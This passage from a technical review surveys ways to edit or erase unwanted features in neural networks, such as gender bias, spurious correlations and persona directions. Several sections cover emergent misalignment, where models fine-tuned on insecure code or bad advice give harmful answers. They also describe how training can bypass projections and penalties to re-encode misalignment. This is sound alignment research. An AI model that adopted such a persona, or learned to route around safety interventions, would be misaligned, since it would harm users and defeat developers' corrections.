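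GRADIEND ranked highest among the corrections that change only the weights, just ahead of further training on text with swapped gender words (0.44). INLP alone ranked higher than GRADIEND, and combining the two ranked highest overall. But the combination needs INLP's extra step every time the model runs, so it loses the main practical advantage of a weight edit.

The last two rows show that a better rank is weak evidence that an edit has neutralized gender. Drechsel and Herbold used the same decoder to make deliberately biased models. Their female-biased BERT-base gave female names a probability of 0.948 and male names 0.034. Yet the deliberately biased models ranked well above the unedited ones, and on StereoSet alone the female-biased version ranked as high as the balanced one (0.51 and 0.50).

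Results for race and religion were poorer. An edit along the scale from Asian to White ranked 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the unedited models, but the StereoSet language score fell by 5.5 points. An edit from Black to White ranked 0.36, below the unedited models. The three edits for religion ranked between 0.42 and 0.44, compared with 0.33 without an edit. Drechsel and Herbold attribute the poorer results partly to noisier training sentences, in which "Christian" may be a first name and "white" a colour. Each edit also covers only two groups, so it leaves bias towards a third group unchanged.

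### Editing a small selection of weights

GRADIEND can change every weight outside the prediction layer. Mamta, Chigrupaatii and Ekbal (2024), in *BiasWipe*, instead set a few hundred weights of a toxic-comment classifier to zero. They need the trained classifier and harmless template sentences, such as "hug lesbian", that it wrongly flags because of an identity word. They compute each weight's Shapley value on these sentences with and without the identity word, then set to zero the 100 weights whose values differ most. They don't describe how they estimated Shapley values for networks with more than 100 million weights.

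After three rounds, BERT's false-positive gap, the measure Liu and Avci used, fell from 6.10 to 2.40 for "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian". Accuracy on ordinary comments fell only from 96.8% to 96.3%. RoBERTa's gap fell from 7.31 to 2.76. However, the sentences used to choose the weights came from the same templates used to measure the gap.

Removing more than 100 weights per round widened the gap in false negatives, meaning that the share of toxic sentences the classifier missed varied more between identity words. Removing 250 weights in the third round reduced BERT's accuracy on the templates by about 4%.

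Mamta and colleagues removed weights for "lesbian" from a classifier trained on tweets. The false-positive rate fell from 43% to 1% for sentences with "gay", but only from 96% to 44% for sentences with "lesbian". The weights may have made the classifier more likely to flag sentences in general. Accuracy on real tweets hardly changed, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but the researchers don't report how often the classifier missed abuse in these templates.

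Retraining the selected weights is less drastic than removing them. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, do this with 240 pairs of sentences about people in various occupations. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". The method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning, has three steps:

1. It divides the model's weight matrices into rows or columns. BERT-base has about 114,000 such groups by one division and 88,000 by the other.
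2. For each group, it computes the gradients of the two pronouns' probabilities and their cosine similarity. A high similarity means that both pronouns call for the same change, as they would for grammar. A low one suggests that the group matters for gender.
3. It updates only the k groups with the lowest similarity, in the direction that makes the stereotypical pronoun less likely. Statistics from news text determine which pronoun that is for each occupation.

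With k = 3,000, BERT-base's StereoSet score across all kinds of stereotype fell from 56.9% to 53.4%, and its language score fell from 87.3% to 83.7%. On a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotypical sentences that the model preferred barely changed, from 55.1% to 54.8%. The method made ALBERT, a smaller model, worse. Its StereoSet score went from exactly 50% to 48.1%, and its language score fell by three points. The method had almost no effect when Yu and colleagues used the model's current predictions to choose which pronoun to make less likely.

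Lutz, Choenni and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, compare two models instead of two sentences. They fine-tuned BERT twice on the same Wikipedia sentences, swapping the gendered words so that one version always matched the stereotype and the other always contradicted it. They then pruned both models by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. One selection rule picks the weights that survived in only one of the two models, which were fewer than 0.5% of the total. The other picks the surviving weights whose values differ most between the models. The edit changes each selected weight θ of the target model to

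θ + α·(θ_ref − θ)

where θ_ref is the same weight in the other model. At α = 1 the target copies the other model's weight, at α = 2 it goes twice as far, and at a negative α it moves away. Lutz and colleagues also tried setting the selected weights to zero.

The main measure was WEAT, which compares how strongly a model associates male and female words with science and art. A score of zero means no bias. The stereotypical model scored 0.93 and the anti-stereotypical one −0.75. Nearly all the edits moved the score in the intended direction, and α = 2 could bring it to zero. Most edits barely affected how well the model predicted text, but setting the weights with the largest differences to zero severely damaged it. Values of α above 5 or below −5 also harmed the model and gave inconsistent results on the other bias measures.

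These experiments were favourable to the method because the researchers had planted the bias, and WEAT tests many of the associations they planted. They also edited a model fine-tuned on separate, unaltered Wikipedia text. Moving its weights away from those of the stereotypical model removed the bias measured by WEAT, but using the anti-stereotypical model as the reference gave mixed results.

For image classifiers, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, reduce the selection to one weight. They treat the spurious feature as if it were a class, for example "male" in a network that classifies hair colour. They copy the network and train only the copy's last layer to recognize the feature. Each connection then receives the score

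(gradient size for the feature) × (activation for the feature) × H(gradients)/H(activations)

where H is the entropy across classes, which is high when a quantity is spread evenly over them. The score favours connections whose activations are concentrated in few classes, so that an edit should disturb the other classes less. The supporting proof assumes that all the classes that activate a connection are equally likely.

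Hakemi and colleagues replace the weight of the top-scoring connection with a value that turns the decision boundary for the feature perpendicular to its original position, and make the same change in the original network. They report accuracy similar to or better than that of methods that retrain the network. They also want the strength of the edit to be adjustable, because some spurious features are useful in moderation. For instance, a bird is more likely to be a seagull if the sea is in the background.

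Suppose the weights that define the boundary are (2, 1). Changing the first weight to −0.5 makes the new weights perpendicular to the old ones, since 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0, so changes in the activations along (2, 1) no longer affect the output. But as with concept directions, the weights that best detect a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature shifts the activations. If the feature shifts them along (1, 0), its effect on the output changes from 2 to −0.5, so the edit reverses the effect instead of removing it.

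### Whether the choice of weights matters

Editing weights doesn't require interpreting them. *BiasEdit* (2025) trains small editor networks to generate the weight changes for a language model. One loss term minimizes the difference between the probabilities that the edited model gives to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a sentence, and a second preserves its language ability. Both terms are computed from the model's behaviour alone, without measuring how it represents gender.

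The interpretability-based methods also use the model's behaviour to choose the final edit. Drechsel and Herbold choose q and α by how balanced the outputs are, Yu and colleagues choose when to stop training by the StereoSet score, and Mamta and colleagues settled on 100 weights by comparing error gaps. Interpretation makes the search much smaller. GRADIEND, for example, reduces a choice of millions of weight changes to two numbers. To find out whether the smaller search leads to better edits, researchers have to compare the selected weights with others.

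Yu and colleagues compared their selection with updating every weight. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Weights updated | StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 56.9 | 87.3 |
| BERT-base | selected | 53.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT-base | all | 51.3 | 59.6 |
| RoBERTa | none | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa | selected | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| RoBERTa | all | 54.2 | 68.3 |

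Updating every weight reduced bias further but ruined the models' language ability. This doesn't show that the selection rule found the right weights, because updating only about 3% of the weight groups in BERT is also a smaller change, and taking smaller steps on all the weights might give a similar balance between bias and language ability. Yu and colleagues mention that choosing weights at random gave results like those from updating all of them, but they give no figures.

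In the most direct test, Lutz and colleagues applied their edits to the same number of randomly chosen weights. Bias changed little or not at all, even at large values of α, so the choice of weights mattered. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because each weight moves in proportion to the difference between the two models. Choosing the weights with the largest differences therefore makes a larger total change than choosing equally many at random from the weights shared by both models.

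This objection is weaker when the edit sets weights to zero. Pruning removes the smallest weights first, so weights that survived in only one model are probably small in both. Setting them to zero should then be a smaller change than setting random surviving weights to zero, yet it affected bias more.

Mamta and colleagues report no test with random weights, so removing 100 other weights might also have made their classifier flag fewer sentences. Drechsel and Herbold compare GRADIEND with many other corrections, but not with a random change of the same size. Their deliberately biased models are a partial substitute. Reversing the sign of q in BERT-base reversed which names the model preferred, so the direction controls gender. But the female-biased, male-biased and balanced edits all improved the average rank, so testing a random vector of the same length as α·(q·w_d + b_d) would help show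 how much of that improvement depends on the direction.

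## Keeping fine-tuning from teaching the feature

The edits in the previous section correct a model that has already learned an unwanted feature. A developer can also try to stop a language model from learning the feature during fine-tuning. This is hardest when the feature predicts the right answer in every training example. Giving some examples more weight doesn't help then, because none of them contradicts the feature.

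### Concept ablation fine-tuning

One solution, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), hides the feature from the model while it trains. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

The developer first looks for directions in activation space that represent the feature. They can fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's activations from the new ones, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components, each with its own direction. A person then reads the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction and decides which ones the model should not use. This takes only the training data and some answers to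 generic chat prompts, so the developer doesn't need examples of the failure.

The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, this time projecting out the unwanted directions. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the activations a become

a′ = a − VVᵀa

After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model as usual.

The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs equal the label throughout the training data, shows why this can work. If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent raises them equally until each is ½. If the projection sets x₂ to zero, the gradient for w₂ is also zero, so w₂ stays at zero and w₁ rises to 1. Restoring x₂ afterwards doesn't change the output, because its weight is zero. In a deep network, the projection also removes the unwanted directions from the gradients that reach earlier layers,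 so training doesn't push those layers to produce more of the feature.

But if w₂ starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3. CAFT can prevent new reliance on a feature, but it doesn't remove reliance the model learned in pretraining.

### Two tasks without counterexamples

In the gender task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the pronoun's gender also matched the stereotype for the profession. In the double multiple-choice task, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. A spurious correlation held throughout this training data too. The researchers reversed both correlations in the test data, so a model that relied on them would be wrong almost every time.

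Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the wrong rule on the gender task and on most pairs of topics. In some cases, CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components on these tasks. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method eliminated the spurious gender correlation but succeeded in only 10 of 16 double multiple-choice scenarios.

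One of the failures involved a question about subject-verb agreement and a question about pronouns. These concepts are so closely related that the researchers had difficulty isolating a direction for each.

### Insecure code

Fine-tuning can also teach an unintended general trait. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The unwanted feature here is something like a malicious persona that fits all of the training examples.

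kh4dien and colleagues applied CAFT to two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Some of the directions they removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Principal components worked best this time, reducing the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen and sixfold in Mistral. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, gives a tenfold reduction. These ratios are imprecise because the rates are only a few percent to begin with, so a handful of answers can change them considerably.

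CAFT does not seem to work simply by making the model learn less. CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples of insecure code, when compared at the same level of code vulnerability. Removing directions that a person had selected also worked better than removing random directions or the highest-ranked ones, so human judgement contributed something.

That judgement takes a lot of manual work, and automated interpretation was less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that CAFT needs a new sparse autoencoder for each model and that nobody has tested it across the paper's range of models, which have 4 billion to 671 billion weights. The first objection doesn't apply when CAFT uses principal components instead. kh4dien and colleagues expect adding examples of good behaviour to work better against emergent misalignment, and propose CAFT for cases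 where a developer has no such examples.

### Subtracting or adding the direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested similar interventions on other Qwen2.5 models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in their experiments, projecting out a persona direction during training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left them at 4.4%. In a model trained on bad medical advice, projection reduced the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%.

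However, steering the model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction didn't raise it. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction is not a general remedy, because with openly harmful data the persona may be only part of a more distributed solution. But projection helped with the same kind of data, so whether the direction is projected out or subtracted may matter more than the kind of data.

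Suppose the original model's activation along the persona direction is 1 and the training data favour a value of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If the developer subtracts 2 throughout training, the weights have to produce 5, and the activation stays at 5 when the subtraction stops. If the developer adds 2 instead, the activation is already 3, so the weights can keep producing 1. Projection sets the activation to zero whatever the weights produce, so changing what they produce along this direction doesn't reduce the training loss.

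This explains why adding an unwanted direction during training, a method called preventative steering, can have the same benefit as projecting it out. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that earlier tests of the method checked only whether models kept their general capabilities. In their tests on three models, preventative steering also changed refusal behaviour, to a degree that depended on the trait.

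### Finding the direction in the weight update

CAFT depends on someone recognizing the unwanted direction. GRASP, the method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, searches for it in the weights instead. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it a matrix ΔW, the product of two much smaller matrices.

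GRASP starts with an ordinary fine-tune and uses singular value decomposition to split each weight change ΔW into a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term measures the incoming activation along v, scales the result by σ, and writes it along u. GRASP treats the strongest term as the unwanted feature.

A theorem gives conditions under which this is correct. It treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients from N training examples, and divides each gradient into a spurious part and a task part. It then makes three assumptions:

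- The spurious part is α·u_S·v_Sᵀ, where the directions u_S and v_S are the same for every example and only the positive number α varies.
- The average task part, μ, is spread about evenly over r perpendicular directions, because the task is varied. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability. The rest of the task part is independent noise of typical size τ.
- The average of α, written ᾱ, is much larger than both the size of μ and τ/√N. This is the earlier assumption that an unexpected link between feature and task produces large gradients.

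Under these assumptions, the strongest term's directions u₁ and v₁ satisfy

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − (a term of order τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 would mean that GRASP had found the directions exactly. If ᾱ is five times the size of μ and r is 16, the bound is 0.9 minus the noise term. More examples reduce only the noise term. The theorem also describes a simplified version of training, because real gradients change as the weights change. In the experiments, the strongest term was on average 2.3 to 2.8 times as large as the second in two of the three models. This supports the idea of a single dominant component, but doesn't show that the component is the spurious one.

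The developer then discards the first fine-tune and starts again, replacing each gradient matrix g with

g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩·u₁v₁ᵀ

where the angle brackets multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. If u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0), for example, this sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the others alone. Unlike CAFT, GRASP keeps the feature available in the activations during training, so the model can still use what it learned about the feature in pretraining.

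The table shows results for a 32-billion-weight coding model trained on insecure code. The original model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time. The percentages of misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. The labelled direction is the average activation for misaligned answers minus the average for aligned ones.

| Method | Misaligned answers, % | Vulnerable code, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
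| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP produced no misaligned answers out of 800, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. After three passes, it almost matched ordinary fine-tuning on the code task. CAFT scored six to nine points below ordinary fine-tuning on that task, although its abstract reports no drop in performance on the training distribution. Differences between the two papers' evaluations may explain part of this discrepancy.

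In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without changing how closely the model followed the medical style of the training data. Another method takes a direction from the same weight update and projects it out of the activations. Applied during training, it reduced misaligned answers only to 1.3%. Applied only when running the finished model, it reduced them to 0.3%, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions and followed the medical style much less closely.

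The third experiment used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the measured probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 0.397. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 before training to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

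None of the comparisons used a random direction. In the medical model, the strongest term accounted for about 60% of the update's variance, so blocking it also restricts learning considerably. The high score on the code task is the best evidence that GRASP blocked the persona rather than learning in general.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Developers also train language models on preferences, using pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one is marked as better. Such pairs can reward an unwanted feature, such as heavy formatting, because it often appears in the better response. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, correct the reward itself. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, they replace it with

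r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept. The score can come from a sparse autoencoder component, a concept direction or a probe.

In the standard theory of preference training, the best new model gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how far the model can move from the original. Suppose two responses are equally probable and equally good, but one uses bold type and gets a reward of 1 instead of 0. With β = 1, training makes the bold response 2.7 times as probable as the other. If s is 1 for bold type and λ is 1, subtracting λs makes the rewards equal, and the responses stay equally probable. With λ = 2, the plain response becomes 2.7 times as probable as the bold one, so a larger λ can push the model away from the concept.

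Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolci, a public preference dataset. They counted bold type, dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables by searching the model's answers for their symbols, so their measure of success did not depend on the interpretability tools. Correcting the reward and removing affected tokens from the training data worked best, usually with little loss on general benchmarks, but targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Using scores from sparse autoencoders was more specific but reduced formatting less.

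Dolci also contains examples that teach models to comply with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, correcting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. This method worked less well on narrow behaviours. Of the four the researchers targeted, including flattery in answers about physics, only inventing web links fell by a statistically significant amount. They suggest that the other behaviours were too closely tied to broader ones, and that the preference data contained too little information to separate them.

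### Whether training finds another way

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, claims that simply projecting a concept out of the gradient eventually fails. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. If the developer projects out the pirate directions, the model learns another way to express the style. A footnote limits the claim to data implying that "the model needs to learn a given concept". The essay presents no experiment supporting this.

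The condition in the footnote matters because w₁ alone can bring the loss to zero in the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ both equal the label. Nothing then pushes the model to use another copy of x₂. If x₁ is noisy, some error remains, and training can reduce it by using any copy of x₂ that the projection misses. Pirate text is like the noisy case because mathematical ability doesn't help a model predict the word "matey".

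The closest published test of the claim is the gradient projection with a labelled direction in the table above. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* attributes the rise to the model encoding the persona along new directions. But the model had learned much less of the code task after one pass, so the low misalignment at that point may be partly due to too little training.

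Training with GRASP showed no relapse in three passes, even though GRASP also projects gradients. This conflicts with a simple reading of Goodfire's claim, but "eventually" could mean longer training. GRASP also takes its directions from the changes that training made to each of 448 weight matrices, while Goodfire's footnote is about a direction chosen in advance. Writing insecure code may also not require a malicious persona, in which case the footnote's condition isn't met.

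Stronger evidence that training can find another way comes from a penalty instead of a projection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect financial advice. They first selected 20 sparse autoencoder components that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For components that increase with misalignment, the added loss was

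λ · average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the activation of component k and zₖ⁰ is its value in a frozen copy of the original model. A mirror-image term covered components that decrease. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty had reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one gave a similar reduction with almost no extra incoherence. Penalizing random components, or simply those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

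With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It returned even when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers weren't necessary. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's eliminated misalignment again. A new search found other components in the same layer that could control misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the rate lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the model had come to represent misalignment in ways the first penalty didn't cover. This fits Goodfire's condition, since the training task was to give bad advice.

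Image models can have the same redundancy. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares removing one direction for a spurious concept with retraining a classifier on altered images. On portraits, removal scored lower than retraining on the paper's measure of improvement (22.6 versus 70.6) because the model had spread the concept over several directions.

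CAFT is consistent with Goodfire's claim because it removes the feature from the activations as well as the gradients. Goodfire names CAFT as an inspiration. CAFT could still fail in a similar way, though. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the model may learn to bypass the projection if the chosen directions don't capture the whole concept, or may learn a different unwanted rule that nobody anticipated.

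Subtracting a concept from the reward avoids part of the problem, because it changes which responses training favours rather than blocking one way of producing them. Bhalla and colleagues found evidence for this difference when they tried to increase refusals by steering activations during training. The refusal direction became less effective at controlling the trained model, and recomputing it only partly fixed this. The correction still depends on how well the score s detects the concept. If s detects bold type in web pages but not in scientific documents, the reward for bold type in scientific documents remains.

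## Concept erasure

Concept erasure aims to change a network's activations so that a predictor, usually a linear one, can't recover the unwanted feature from them. If the information never reaches later layers, they can't use it. Penalties and weight edits, by contrast, change how the network uses the feature but may leave it in the activations. Erasure requires activations labelled for the feature, but no gradients through the network and usually no task labels. Erasure keeps its projection in place when the network runs, whereas CAFT uses this kind of projection only during training.

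### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel and others developed iterative null-space projection (INLP) in Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the feature and then remove from the activations the direction that the classifier uses. If w is the classifier's weight vector, each activation vector a becomes

a′ = a − w·(w · a)/(w · w)

After the projection, the classifier's score is the same for every example. Another classifier may still find the feature along other directions, so the method trains a new one on the projected activations and repeats the procedure until no classifier does better than always guessing the feature's more common value. For a feature with two values, each round removes one dimension.

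This can remove too much, as in the earlier example with activations (t + n, n). Suppose the feature t is 1 or −1 equally often, and n is independent of t with variance 1. Projecting out the best classifier's direction, (1, −1), leaves t/2 + n in both activations, which still partly predicts t. A second round sets both activations to zero, which removes n as well as t.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a collection of word embeddings. Before INLP, a linear classifier could tell stereotypically male words from female ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from word pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7%.

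### The minimax version

RLACE, the method in Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for a single projection that defeats every linear predictor at once. It solves

min over θ, max over P of Σₙ loss(tₙ, θ · P a(xₙ))

where θ is the weight vector of a predictor and P is an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. Training alternates between adjusting θ to lower the loss and adjusting P to raise it. Averages of projections are generally not projections, which makes the search over P difficult, so RLACE allows these averages during the search.

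In the example, the best projection removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0, n), which contains no trace of t. The removed direction is that of the covariance between the activations and the feature, which Ravfogel and colleagues prove is the right one to remove for linear regression. INLP starts from the classifier's direction instead, so it may need more rounds. On GloVe, RLACE brought the accuracy of linear classifiers at predicting gender close to 50% by removing one dimension, which INLP had not achieved after removing 20. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy.

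An even simpler method projects out the difference between the two groups' average activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. However, INLP did better on WEAT, the test of stereotypical associations.

### The closed form

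Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that needs no training:

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − ā)

- ā is the average activation vector.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations with one another. If Σ is their covariance matrix, W is the pseudoinverse of Σ^½, which is the ordinary inverse if one exists.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the feature.
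- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The formula therefore isolates the part of the activation that covaries with the feature, converts it back to the original units and subtracts it. For a feature with two values and an invertible Σ, it simplifies to

r(a) = a − c·(w · (a − ā))/(w · c), with w = Σ⁻¹c

where c is the covariance between the activations and the feature, and w is the direction of the best least-squares classifier. LEACE thus measures the feature with the classifier's direction and subtracts it along the covariance direction, whereas P-ClArC uses one direction for both.

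In the example, c is (1, 0) and w is (1, −1). The measured quantity is t, and subtracting it from the first activation leaves (n, n). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 when RLACE replaces t + n with zero. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine transformation (a linear transformation plus a constant) that gives the same guarantee.

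The guarantee follows from a theorem that no linear predictor can do better than a constant under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. If the averages are equal, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same constant for every class, because it is the prediction at the class's average activation. By Jensen's inequality, when the loss is convex, its average over a class is at least its value at the class's average prediction, so always predicting that constant is at least as good. If the averages differ, a linear predictor can beat every constant under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

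### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often for class A and always 0 for class B, and the classes are equally common. The activation averages zero in both classes, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns a weight of zero. Yet a rule that assigns values above 0.5 to class A and the rest to class B is right for half of A and all of B, which gives 75% accuracy. The absolute value of the activation separates the classes completely.

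The threshold rule is a linear classifier, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss. *Null It Out* defines protection by accuracy, so under that definition these activations still reveal the class. Neither definition accounts for the absolute value, which a network can compute with two ReLU units as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A linear layer can then read the class from the result.

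The theorem also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' embeddings of celebrity portraits. On the fitting data, linear probes for the erased attributes had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new portraits, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks reached between 0.863 and 0.903.

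Erasing a concept more thoroughly tends to remove more of the other information too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the feature became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that perfect erasure may also remove other information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without such damage requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

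### Folding a projection into the weights

Erasure can be a weight edit. If a transformation Pa + b comes directly before a linear layer with weights M and constant d, then

M(Pa + b) + d = (MP)a + (Mb + d)

so the developer can replace M with MP, adjust the constant and delete the extra step. Ravfogel and colleagues used this identity to inspect an INLP correction of a classifier that counted words. The weights that changed most belonged to "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her".

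Suppose the last layer in the running example has weights (1, 1), so it outputs (t + n) + n = t + 2n. Folding LEACE into the layer changes the weights to (0, 2) and the output to 2n, which removes the feature and preserves the effect of n. The RLACE projection gives weights (0, 1) and an output of n. Both sets of weights are perpendicular to the covariance direction (1, 0), so the RR-ClArC penalty along that direction would be zero. Erasure in a last linear layer therefore reaches in one step the result that training with the penalty approaches as λ grows, but it doesn't retrain the remaining weights to compensate for lost accuracy.

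Further training can undo a projection folded into the weights, because nothing keeps the new weights perpendicular to the erased direction. If the projection remains a separate step, a retrained layer can't bring the direction back, but it can still use whatever the projection missed. Nonlinear functions after the projection, such as the absolute value, can also make the feature linearly readable again.

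Skip connections can also carry the feature past the projection. They add a block's input a to its output F(a), so the next block receives a + F(a). If the developer folds P into the first weight matrix of F, the next block receives a + F(Pa), and the unprojected a still contains the feature. The developer would have to project the sum, or fold a projection into every layer that takes the sum as input.

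Concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues' procedure for whole language models, applies a LEACE eraser at the input of every transformer block. They fit the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately on the original model might not remove the feature completely.

### Removing information and removing use

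Researchers have often tested erasure on Bias in Bios, a collection of almost 400,000 short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicts each person's profession from the biography. The usual measure of bias is the true-positive gap, the difference between the percentage of men in a profession whom the classifier labels correctly and the same percentage for women. The table shows the 2022 results of Ravfogel and colleagues for BERT, using the root mean square of the gap across professions.

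| BERT | Erasure | Gender accuracy, % | Profession accuracy, % | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | none | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| Not fine-tuned | RLACE, 1 dimension | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |
| Not fine-tuned | INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 96.9 | 85.1 | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned | RLACE, 1 dimension | 54.6 | 85.1 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0 | 85.0 | 0.113 |

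Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so both methods removed nearly all the linear information about gender. In the fine-tuned model, however, RLACE reduced the gap by only 0.006, less than its standard deviation of 0.011 between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between the two measures "is not clear cut".

One reason may be that they retrained the last layer after the projection, so it could then rely on other clues. Belrose and colleagues' results support this explanation. On BERT without fine-tuning, LEACE lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased activations recovered 0.8 points of accuracy, but the gap rose to 0.158. Erasure also equalizes the averages for men and women across all professions, so it can leave differences within a profession,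 which are what the gap measures.

A small, informal test on a language model had a similar result. Its bias score measured how strongly the model favoured "he" in sentences about men and "she" in sentences about women, from 0 for no preference to 1. Erasing a gender direction lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.73 with RLACE and to 0.82 with INLP. Reversing the activation along the direction, instead of erasing the direction, changed the score to −0.29 with RLACE and 0.68 with INLP. The RLACE direction therefore strongly influenced the pronouns, even though removing it left most of the preference. The test used the same sentences that were used to find the directions, and the edits somewhat damaged the model's text.

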